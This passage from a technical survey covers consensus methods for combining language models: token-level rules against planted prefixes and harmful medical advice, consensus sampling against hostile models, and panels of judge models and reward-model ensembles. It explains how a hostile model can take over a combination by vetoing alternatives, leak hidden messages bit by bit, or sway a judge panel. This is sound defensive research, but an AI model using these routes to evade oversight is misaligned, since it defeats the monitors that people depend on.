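The base-relative rule is not better in every case. Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, one teacher gives them 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and the other gives them 0.38, 0 and 0.62. Both teachers favor the first token more than the base model does. The minimum rule gives that token a probability of 1, while the base-relative rule gives it only about 0.30, because it restores the base probabilities of the two tokens on which the teachers disagree. If the first token represents the skill the developer wanted, the base-relative rule weakens that skill.

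### Planted prefixes and hidden preferences

In the simplest experiment, two sources each taught Qwen3-8B to end its answers with a joke. One also taught it to begin them with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The student trained with the minimum rule added the joke to 301 of 320 answers and never used either prefix.

Narang and colleagues then hid the unwanted behaviour using subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed the base model to prefer pandas or eagles and had it write sequences of numbers. They trained each teacher on one set of sequences along with the joke examples. Filtering the data for mentions of animals can't remove such a preference. With the base-relative rule, the student added the joke to 86.2% of answers, and its rates of naming the two animals exceeded the base model's by a total of 0.55 percentage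 points.

Narang and colleagues also tried the rules without training, on models available only through an interface. They used system prompts to give copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct the same instruction to add a joke but different animal preferences, and did the same with Kimi K2.6. The base-relative rule reduced the excess preference from 64–75% to 2.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 34–41% to 1.5% for Kimi. Because the interfaces returned only a few likely tokens, the prompted copies sometimes had none in common. The minimum rule then returned no answer, which happened on 31% of the animal questions for GPT-3.5 and 22% for Kimi. The researchers had chosen a weak wording for the preference because stronger wordings caused more of these failures on GPT-3.5.

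### Unsafe medical advice

The most realistic test combined a useful skill with harmful advice. Four teachers based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to recognise what users want from a voice assistant. They also trained on 7,049 medical questions, some teachers with bad answers and the others with good ones. The teachers trained on bad answers gave harmful advice 49–58% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of medical answers that were bad when one, two or three of the four teachers had learned from bad answers. It also shows the range of accuracy on the voice-assistant task. Pooling means training one model on all the data, and merging means averaging the teachers' parameter changes. The student learned from the base-relative rule's answers.

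| Method | One bad teacher | Two | Three | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 21.3 | 23.8 | 42.5 | 85.0–86.4 |
| Merged parameters | 6.3 | 23.8 | 36.3 | 87.2 |
| Minimum rule | 10.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 86.7–87.8 |
| Base-relative rule | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 86.7–86.9 |
| Student | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 86.4–87.5 |

The untrained base model scored 65.8% on the task and gave bad advice in 1 of 80 answers. The student therefore learned the task and picked up almost none of the harmful behavior, even when three of its four teachers were bad. One good teacher is enough to prevent agreement on a harmful change, and the base-relative rule then falls back on the base model. This works only if the base model is safe, because the rule would restore any flaw the base model already had.

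Each percentage comes from only 80 answers to 16 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The test also made agreement easier than it would be in practice, because all four teachers saw the same task examples and teachers of the same kind differed only in the random seed used in training.

### When unanimity is too strict

The minimum rule requires the teachers to be unanimous, so it fails if even one source omits the wanted skill. When Narang and colleagues removed the jokes from one of four sources, the rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. A quorum rule solves this by scoring each token with the $q$-th highest probability among the teachers. With $q = 3$, the combination added the joke to 104 of 128 answers, and the student trained on its output added it to 115. Neither produced any of the sources' prefixes.

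The threshold has to be higher than the number of sources that share any flaw, and no higher than the number that teach the skill. In the medical test with a quorum of three, 1 of 80 answers contained bad advice when there was one bad teacher, 13 when there were two, and 36 when there were three. That last rate, 45%, is about as bad as the rate from pooling the data. A developer who doesn't know how many sources share a flaw can't choose the threshold safely.

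The minimum rule can also miss agreement when sources use different wording. When one source introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the rule kept only 5 of 128. One fix is to have each teacher generate several short continuations, and let those with similar meanings add probability to one another's first tokens. This raised the count to 111. The test was easy, though, because the system reduced each continuation to its label before comparing meanings.

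### Agreement on complete answers

Narang and colleagues also compared their rules with consensus sampling, which accepts a complete answer only if the models agree on it enough, and otherwise abstains. In the prefix experiment it abstained on every request, because an answer that begins with "Eagle:" is extremely unlikely under the "Topaz:" teacher, and vice versa. Rules that work on single tokens can drop the prefix and keep the rest of the answer.

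In the medical test, under the cautious assumption that only one of the four teachers was safe, consensus sampling gave no bad advice but answered only 1 or 2 of the 80 requests. Under the assumption that three were safe, in the panel where that was true, it answered 78 and gave bad advice once. The token-level rules answered every request but have no comparable guarantee. Agreement on each token is also much weaker than agreement on the complete text, as the memorised passage showed.

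### Where consensus fails

Training the student doesn't always preserve the protection. In a separate experiment, five teachers learned from bad medical data and one from good data, and all six also learned to tell jokes. The base-relative rule gave bad advice in 5 of 320 answers and kept the joke in 251. Its student gave bad advice in 12 and kept the joke in 203. Other differences between the two runs may explain part of the gap. The minimum rule gave bad advice 22 times, not much better than the 28 from pooling the data.

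Consensus can't remove a flaw that all the sources share, such as an error on the websites from which every vendor collects its data. Narang and colleagues didn't test independently collected datasets, or suppliers who know the consensus rule and adapt their data to it. A hostile supplier may not even need to adapt its data, because by selling under several names it can supply enough of the sources to create the agreement that the method treats as evidence.

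## Consensus sampling when some models may be hostile

When a combination requires agreement, any member can veto an output, so a hostile member can choose the output by vetoing the alternatives. Consensus sampling prevents this by returning nothing when the models agree too little. It compares complete outputs and limits the chance of an unsafe one even if the operator doesn't know which models to trust.

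### How one member takes over

Suppose a trusted model gives one unsafe output a probability of 0.001 and otherwise answers safely. A hostile model gives that output a probability of 0.999999 and divides the rest among the safe answers in the same proportions as the trusted model.

| Rule | Score of the unsafe output | Score of everything else | Unsafe after renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 50% |
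| Product, weights of one half | 0.0316 | 0.0010 | 96.9% |
| Product, weights of 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 99.9% |
| Minimum | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 99.9% |

The mixture is unsafe half the time because it amounts to picking one of the models at random. The agreement-based rules are unsafe far more often. Under the minimum rule, the hostile model can't raise the unsafe output's score above the trusted model's 0.001, but it can push every other output's score close to zero. The scores then add up to only 0.001001, and renormalising multiplies each of them by 999. Renormalisation therefore lets any model that can veto all the alternatives determine the result.

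Adding trusted models doesn't necessarily help. With nine copies of the trusted model and one hostile model, the minimum rule still produces unsafe output 99.9% of the time. In an equal-weight product of the ten, the hostile model needs a more extreme distribution, but it can make the unsafe output the more likely result by assigning a total probability of less than about $10^{-27}$ to everything else. A gap of about 62 between two logits is enough for that.

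*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) shows that the median is harder to manipulate. If two of three models are trusted, the median probability of an output is never below the lower of the two trusted probabilities. The medians therefore add up to at least the trusted models' overlap, so renormalising multiplies them by at most one divided by that overlap. But there is no known efficient way to sample from the median of whole-output probabilities. The operator also can't tell how strong the protection is, because measuring the overlap requires knowing which models are trusted.

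### The algorithm

Kalai and colleagues therefore give up the guarantee of an answer. The operator chooses $k$ models, the number $s$ of them assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw a complete output $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$, and sort these from lowest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to highest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
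3. Return $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}$$

4. If $y$ is rejected, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

The ratio is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them, so it never exceeds 1. It is close to 1 when the models give $y$ similar probabilities and close to 0 when only a few models were likely to generate it. With $s = 1$, the method resembles CP-Δ, the copyright algorithm from the previous section, which didn't have to handle hostile models.

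If two models independently write the same text, it is fairly safe to return even if one of them is hostile, because the other would have written it anyway. Long texts almost never match exactly, so the algorithm instead uses the ratio to compare the probabilities the models assign to a text.

In the two-model example with $s = 1$, the hostile model usually proposes the unsafe output. The lowest probability either model assigns to this output is 0.001 and the average is 0.5005, so the algorithm accepts it about once in every 500 proposals. The table shows the overall result for different numbers of rounds.

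| Rounds $R$ | Unsafe output | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.7% |
| Unlimited | 99.9% | 0% |

With one round, the combination is as safe as the trusted model but almost never answers. Beyond about 700 rounds, it is more dangerous than choosing a model at random. With unlimited rounds, its output distribution becomes the renormalised minimum of the models' distributions.

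The method needs the true probability that each model assigns to a complete output. The guarantee doesn't cover a hostile model that can misreport its probabilities, so the operator should compute them from the model itself. Outside developers can't use the method with the leading closed models because they can't obtain those probabilities.

### Why the risk is limited

Let $g(y)$ be the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to $y$. In a single round, the algorithm draws $y$ with probability equal to its average over all models, then accepts it with probability equal to the ratio above. The average over all models cancels, so the round returns $y$ with probability $g(y)$, and it returns some output with probability $Z = \sum_y g(y)$.

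To return $y$ in a later round, the algorithm must have rejected everything before it. Over $R$ rounds, the probability of returning $y$ is therefore

$$q(y) = g(y)\,\big[1 + (1-Z) + \dots + (1-Z)^{R-1}\big] \le R\,g(y)$$

Now take any set $U$ of unsafe outputs and any group $S$ of $s$ models. The average of the $s$ lowest probabilities can't exceed the average over any particular $s$ models. Adding up the outputs in $U$ gives

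$$q(U) \le R\sum_{y\in U} g(y) \le R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in S} p_i(U)$$

This holds for every group of $s$ models, including the safest group, so the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, whatever the others do. The algorithm doesn't need a definition of "unsafe" or a way to identify the safe models. But if the operator overestimates how many models are safe, the average includes a dangerous model and the bound becomes much weaker.

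### Overlap and abstention

The algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$, so its usefulness depends on $Z$. A hostile model can push $Z$ toward zero when there is only one safe model, as in the example, but not when the safe models are in the majority and overlap.

Suppose that two of three models are safe, their overlap is at least 0.2, and the operator sets $s = 2$. For any output, at most one model can give a probability above the middle of the three, so the middle probability is at least the lower of the two safe ones. These lower safe probabilities sum to the overlap across all outputs, so the middle probabilities sum to at least 0.2. The average of the two lowest probabilities is at least half the middle one, so $Z$ is at least 0.1. Each round therefore has at least a 10% chance of returning an output, and the algorithm abstains after $R$ rounds with probability at most $0.9^R$,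 which is 35% for 10 rounds, 12% for 20 and 0.5% for 50.

More rounds also raise the limit on risk, though the factor $R$ is often higher than necessary. The sum in square brackets in the proof equals $(1-(1-Z)^R)/Z$, which is at most $1/Z$. If the overlap $Z$ is at least 0.1, the risk stays below 10 times the safe models' average, even after 50 rounds. An operator who doesn't know $Z$ has to rely on the factor $R$.

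No rule that always answers can guarantee risk amplification below $1/Z$. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing such a rule with the distribution $g(y)/Z$. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so a different rule must give some output more than $g(y)/Z$. The $s$ models that give that output the lowest probabilities could be the safe ones, in which case the rule gives it more than $1/Z$ times their average probability. In the two-model example, $1/Z$ is 999. An operator who wants less risk amplification than $1/Z$ must accept abstentions or find models that overlap more.

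### Hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues designed the method for harms that nobody can reliably find by reading the output, such as a security flaw planted in working code or a message that a model hides in ordinary text or an image (steganography). Earlier work in cryptography showed that some hidden messages are computationally infeasible to detect, even for a very capable overseer.

The risk bound applies directly to secret messages. Let $U$ be the set of outputs that some decoding method, such as reading the seventeenth letter of each sentence, turns into a secret message. A safe model would produce one of these outputs only by accident, which is extremely unlikely for a long message, and consensus sampling multiplies that probability by at most $R$.

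The information that hostile models can leak is also limited. If the safe models write $R$ candidate outputs in advance, the algorithm can choose among them and keep exactly the same output distribution by changing only the acceptance ratio. The hostile models then influence only which candidate it returns, or whether it abstains. With these $R+1$ possibilities, they can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or about 3.5 bits for 10 rounds.

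This protection also discards good outputs. If one model is much more capable than the rest, no other model might have written its best answers. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the model that seems most capable could also be the hostile one. They give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator approved by the US standards agency NIST. Years later it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

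### Tests

The proofs bound the risk of an unsafe output, but how often the method answers depends on the models and the task. Narang and colleagues compared consensus sampling with their token-level rules. With $s = 1$ and 20 rounds, consensus sampling abstained on almost all the medical questions. With the same four models, it returned 321 to 326 of 360 answers on the voice-assistant task, and about 88% of those were correct. The results differed because the medical answers were free text, while the voice-assistant task required a short structured output with few valid alternatives.

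The results also show that the risk bound can be weak when the safe models aren't very safe. In the panel with three bad teachers, the good one still gave bad advice in 3 of 80 answers, so a bound of twenty times that rate is 75%. Consensus sampling gave no bad advice in this panel, but it returned only one answer.

In an experiment with five bad teachers and one good one, consensus sampling returned 89 of 320 medical answers, of which 2 were bad. That is 2.2% of the returned answers, compared with 1.6% for the base-relative rule, but there were too few failures to tell the two rates apart. Consensus sampling also kept more of the hidden animal preferences than the base-relative rule, although it rarely abstained in that test. Pandas and eagles are ordinary answers to a question about favorite animals, so the safe models also give them substantial probability.

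### Why long answers rarely overlap

Even harmless models can have output distributions with almost no overlap over long texts. Suppose two models write identically except that, wherever a comma and a dash would both work, one uses a dash half the time and the other 60% of the time. If each choice is independent, the overlap shrinks as the text gets longer.

| Number of choices | Overlap |
|---|---|
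| 1 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 |

Real models differ in far more than one behavior. Kalai and colleagues report that Vyas and colleagues found in experiments little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

The overlap doesn't have to decline with length, because a good model tends to continue in the style it started with. If each model in the example made its choice once and kept to it, the overlap would remain 0.90 at any length. Kalai and colleagues suggest training or prompting models to aim for a shared standard distribution. For instance, several large models could write short hints for a small model that is unlikely to hide anything. The small model would then write the answer, and the large models could check it. But the small model may not be able to write what the user needs, even with hints.

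Consensus sampling is a more natural fit for short outputs. When models give a yes-or-no verdict, as on a panel of overseeing models, two of them overlap whenever they assign similar probabilities to "yes". Chemical formulas and factual identifications also leave little room for differences in style.

Another option is to multiply the acceptance ratio by $2^L$, capped at 1. The algorithm then abstains less often, but the risk bound rises to $2^L R$ times the safe models' risk, and hostile models can leak $L$ more bits. Kalai and colleagues argue that this may be acceptable in practice, because the worst case is hard to exploit for a hostile model without access to the safe models' probabilities.

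### Jailbreaks and repeated queries

Consensus sampling protects better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. To make the risk bound fail, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in more than $k-s$ models. A jailbreak can work on many models at once without any access to their training, and if every model is likely to give the harmful answer, consensus sampling will readily output it.

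In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) guessed that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken. Multiplying that by 10 gives a limit of 50%, which is of little use. The limit is more useful for a hidden message that a safe model would produce once in a billion attempts, because 10 times that risk is still negligible.

The guarantee also covers only one response at a time. If the safe models have a one-in-a-million risk per response, with 10 rounds the upper bound on the total risk over 10,000 responses is about 10%. At 3.5 bits per response, a hostile model could in principle leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 74 responses. Near access-freeness has the same limitation, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that a model can satisfy that condition and still enable verbatim copying. The limitation is more serious for agents because they produce many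 outputs in a row, and steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together.

### Asking a human instead of abstaining

Instead of abstaining, which leaves the user without an answer, a system can ask a person for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that learns to act like a human demonstrator. The agent keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and uses the ones that best fit the evidence so far. It sets the probability of taking each action to the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. When the models disagree, these probabilities sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent lets the demonstrator choose.

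The demonstrator's choices also give the agent evidence about which models to drop, so it needs help less often over time. In a toy simulation of a travel agency with about half a million candidate models, the agent asked for help in about 490 of 32,768 steps on average. Simulated clients would leave if recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none left in 20 runs.

The agent's guarantee assumes that one of the candidate models describes the demonstrator correctly. Consensus sampling doesn't need such an assumption, but it doesn't learn from its abstentions, so models that disagree on a prompt will still disagree when the prompt is repeated.

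### Reliable Consensus Sampling

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, first released in December 2025, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose a version that never abstains. Reliable Consensus Sampling runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If it rejects all of them, it chooses up to $s$ finalists with the highest acceptance ratios. For each finalist, it adds up the $n-s$ highest of the $n$ models' probabilities, and it returns the finalist with the highest total.

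This brings back the takeover. With one round, there is only one rejected output to return, so the method is identical to averaging the models. In the two-model example with $s = 1$, more rounds make an unsafe result more likely. The unsafe output has a higher acceptance ratio than the safe ones because the hostile model has vetoed the safe ones more strongly, so the method returns it almost every time it appears among the draws. The result is unsafe about 75% of the time with two rounds and 99.9% with ten.

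The method's safety claim assumes that most models are safe, which isn't true in this example. But even a safe majority isn't enough if the safe models' outputs rarely overlap. Suppose two safe models write long texts with almost no overlap, and a hostile model always writes the same unsafe text. With $s = 2$ and two rounds, both rejected outputs become finalists. The hostile model gives its text a probability near 1, far above what a safe model gives any single long text, so the unsafe text wins if the hostile model is picked in either round. The probability of that is 5/9, or 56%. Averaging the models would produce the unsafe text a third of the time, and consensus sampling would almost always abstain.

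The proof misses this because of what it assumes about the last step. The risk bound is

$$q(U) \le R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the chance of returning an unsafe output after every round has failed. Cui and colleagues treat $(1-Z)^R$ as negligible because $Z$ is positive and $R$ can grow. But $(1-Z)^R$ is exactly the rate at which ordinary consensus sampling abstains, and in their own experiments this averaged 76%. If $R$ is large enough to make the term negligible, ordinary consensus sampling almost never abstains either, and the new step is hardly needed.

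The experiments used output distributions from three Qwen models to represent safe models and perturbed versions of them to represent unsafe ones. Cui and colleagues report how often the final response came from a safe model and how often the method abstained. Subtracting both from 100% gives the share that came from unsafe models.

| Setting (all in %) | Consensus sampling: safe | Unsafe | Abstained | Reliable version: safe | Unsafe |
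|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| Unsafe models colluding | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 32.1 |

Cui and colleagues describe the result as a fivefold increase in the safe rate. Much of the increase comes from the reliable version answering requests on which consensus sampling abstained. Overall, the reliable version returned responses from unsafe models about twice as often as consensus sampling did. But a smaller share of its answers came from unsafe models, especially compared with consensus sampling under collusion, where unsafe models produced over 90% of the few answers returned.

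However, this measure doesn't fit the original guarantee well. Consensus sampling limits what the output contains, regardless of which model proposed it. A hostile model can propose a harmless text that the safe models would also have written. A test of the guarantee would need to measure the harm in the outputs.

Cui and colleagues also propose learning from failures. When an evaluator later judges an output unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. In their simulations, this identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. The method depends on the evaluator recognising the harm afterwards, but well-hidden messages and planted security flaws are designed to avoid detection.

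## Panels of models that oversee other models

Developers often use language models to check other models' output. A judge model may score an answer, pick the better of two answers, or flag text that looks harmful. A panel combines the verdicts of several judges so that one judge's mistake doesn't decide the result. The rules for combining verdicts are the same as for generated text, but a verdict has only two possible values.

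### Why verdicts are easier to combine than text

Two good models' distributions over long answers barely overlap, but yes-or-no verdicts don't have this problem. If one judge puts the probability of harm at $p$ and another at $q$, their overlap is

$$\min(p,q) + \min(1-p,\,1-q) = 1 - |p-q|$$

If two judges choosing between two verdicts give one verdict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their distributions have an overlap of 0.9, even if they would explain their verdicts very differently. The judges don't need a shared vocabulary, and a simple vote doesn't require token probabilities, so closed models can also serve on a panel.

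However, agreement on a verdict is weaker evidence than agreement on a long passage. Two judges that guess at random between two verdicts agree half the time, but chance is very unlikely to explain why two models trained on separate data both give a high probability to the same long passage.

### One faulty judge

Suppose four judges put the probability that an output is harmful at 0.9, and a faulty or hostile fifth puts it at $10^{-12}$. The table also shows the reverse case, in which four judges put the probability at 0.1 and the fifth puts it close to 1. In the last two rows, a judge flags an output if it puts the probability of harm above 0.5.

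| Rule | Four at 0.9, fifth near 0 | Four at 0.1, fifth near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (mixture) | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Average log-odds (product) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Minimum, renormalised | $10^{-11}$ | almost 1 |
| Majority vote | flagged | not flagged |
| Any judge may flag | flagged | flagged |

The fifth judge determines the product's result because log-odds have no limit. The four honest judges contribute 2.2 each, and the fifth contributes −27.6. Even a probability just below about 1 in 6,600 from the fifth judge would bring the combined probability under 0.5. Operators can prevent this by limiting every judge to probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, which raises the result in the first case to 0.70.

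One of five equally weighted judges can move the mean by at most 0.2, but that can still change a close decision. If the four honest judges each gave 0.6 and the fifth gave 0, the mean would be 0.48, and the output would pass. The median is safer, because when at least three of the five judges are honest, it lies between the lowest and highest honest probabilities. The median of verdicts is also easy to compute, since it only requires sorting five numbers.

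If any judge can flag an output, each judge has a veto without renormalisation. A hostile judge can then block harmless outputs, but it can't get a harmful one approved.

Consensus sampling's risk bound also applies to verdicts, but it only limits the panel's risk to a multiple of the safe models' own risk. That limit is of little use when each judge misses one harmful output in ten.

### Votes and false alarms

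Suppose each of five judges misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Judges needed to flag | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| Two | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| Three (majority) | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 41% | 0.00003% |

False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, flagging an output whenever at least one judge flags it would produce about 22,600 false alarms, compared with about 116 for a majority vote.

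A majority vote only helps if each judge is right more than half the time on the kind of case in question. If five independent judges each catch 25% of bad outputs, a majority vote catches about 10% of them, while rejecting any output that at least one judge flags catches 76%. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

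A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four of the 14 judges reject an item raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. However, more than two thirds of the invalid feedback still got through, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

Reviewing models should vote without seeing one another's verdicts. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) tested six models that judged whether content was unsafe. With no information about other reviewers, the majority wrongly flagged 43% of the benign items. When every reviewer was first told that its peers had labelled the item unsafe, the majority flagged every benign item. Misses on harmful items changed little, because the reviewers followed pressure to flag much more readily than pressure to approve.

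### When judges share a blind spot

The calculations above assume that the judges' errors are independent. If half of each judge's misses instead come from a shared blind spot, such as a type of attack that none of them recognises, all five judges miss the same 5% of harmful outputs. On the other 95%, each judge misses about 5.3% independently, which adds only 0.1 points to the majority's misses. The majority therefore misses 5.1% of harmful outputs instead of 0.9%. Flagging an output whenever any judge flags it would still miss 5%, and adding more judges with the same blind spot wouldn't help either.

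A standard way to describe this loss is the effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the average of their errors varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In the example, two judges' misses have a correlation of 0.47, so the five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones. With that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than $1/\rho$, or about 2.1.

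### How similar models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

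Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors affect judging because a judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

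Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that uses the models' full probabilities:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that answers drawn from the two models match, averaged over all questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that answers from two independent models with the same accuracies would match. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, and subtracting $c_{\text{exp}}$ corrects for that.

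Nine judge models marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without access to the correct answers. Similarity and accuracy were measured separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

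Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The models' mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. If that trend continues, panel members will become less independent of each other as they improve, while people find it harder to check the verdicts themselves. The similarity measure covers only questions with fixed options, and Goel and colleagues list free text as an open problem.

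### Panels compared with single judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

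The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Many of the items were ambiguous even to people, but Kohli calculates that the items' difficulty explains only 7% of the gap. On a task of choosing the better of two answers, the panel scored 92.7% and its best member 95.5%.

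Combining the votes with methods that estimate each judge's reliability hardly helped. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation of their errors to 0.46.

An operator needs labelled examples to know which judge is best, so a panel can still help protect against choosing a bad one. Kohli notes that earlier work in favor of panels compared them with the average judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that, in grading by set criteria, the panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge, and was 12.8 points less accurate in one case. By contrast, the combined text generators that Chan and colleagues tested beat their best member on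 most tasks.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on choosing the better of two responses, using one dataset on general quality and one on safety. In the table, accuracy is in percent and ties count as errors.

| Panel | General: average judge → majority | Safety: average judge → majority | Effective judges, general / safety |
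|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66 → 70.5 | 65 → 69.0 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 → 93.3 | 71 → 68.0 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Six closed and five open models | 78 → 91.5 | 67 → 71.3 | 3.8 / 3.1 |

On the general dataset, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their average error correlation was 0.56, although they come from three companies. The error correlation between closed and open models was only 0.07, so mixing them gave the most independent evidence. The mixed panel was also the most accurate on safety, but a difference of three points is uncertain with only 300 safety pairs. On general quality, the three strong models did better without the weaker ones.

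A low average correlation doesn't guarantee a reliable panel. Hossain and colleagues also simulated cases where the judges most influenced by the order of the two responses were wrong together. The average correlation of the ten judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions became less reliable. The formula uses only an average over pairs, so it can hide a small group that fails together. No voting rule was best in every test, and they recommend checking a panel against about 100 trusted examples before relying on it.

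Panels reduce some kinds of error. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that combining judges reduced their average bias in rating sentiment and toxicity. Adding a second judge helped most, and judges beyond the third added little. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety test for models that process sound and images, uses a majority vote of five models to decide whether responses are harmful. On 500 responses, the vote matched the majority of three human annotators 89.6% of the time. That may be good enough to compare models, even though the vote differed from the human majority on about one response in ten.

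### Ensembles of reward models

Judges' errors matter more when a system searches for high-scoring outputs, because the search also finds outputs that the judges overrate. Researchers first studied this with reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score responses. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to choose the best of many candidate responses. With too much optimisation, the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

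Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined five reward models in three ways: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The lowest score protects against overrating as long as one model rates the output correctly, even when another overrates it enough to raise the mean. They measured real quality with a larger reward model instead of people. This larger model also labelled the training data, and they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement.

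They then used each combined score to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. With the noisy labels, choosing by the mean eventually led to worse responses, while choosing by the lowest score or with the disagreement penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

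Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using real human preferences. They compared ensembles whose five members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning with ensembles whose members had also been pretrained separately. On a summarization task, they used a single reward model or an ensemble to choose the best of many summaries, then measured how often it beat an ordinary one. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. The rule for combining the members' scores made little difference. Taking the mean usually did at least as well as the other rules, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

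Even the separately pretrained reward models shared some errors. After a language model was trained for helpfulness against an ensemble of them, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. All the reward models scored these changes as improvements, so no way of combining their scores would have prevented them.

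The takeover problem from consensus sampling also occurs when a panel chooses among candidates. A hostile reward model can give one response a normal score and all the others extremely low ones. That response then has the highest mean and minimum scores, even if the other reward models rank it last. The median score resists this when most of the models are honest.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

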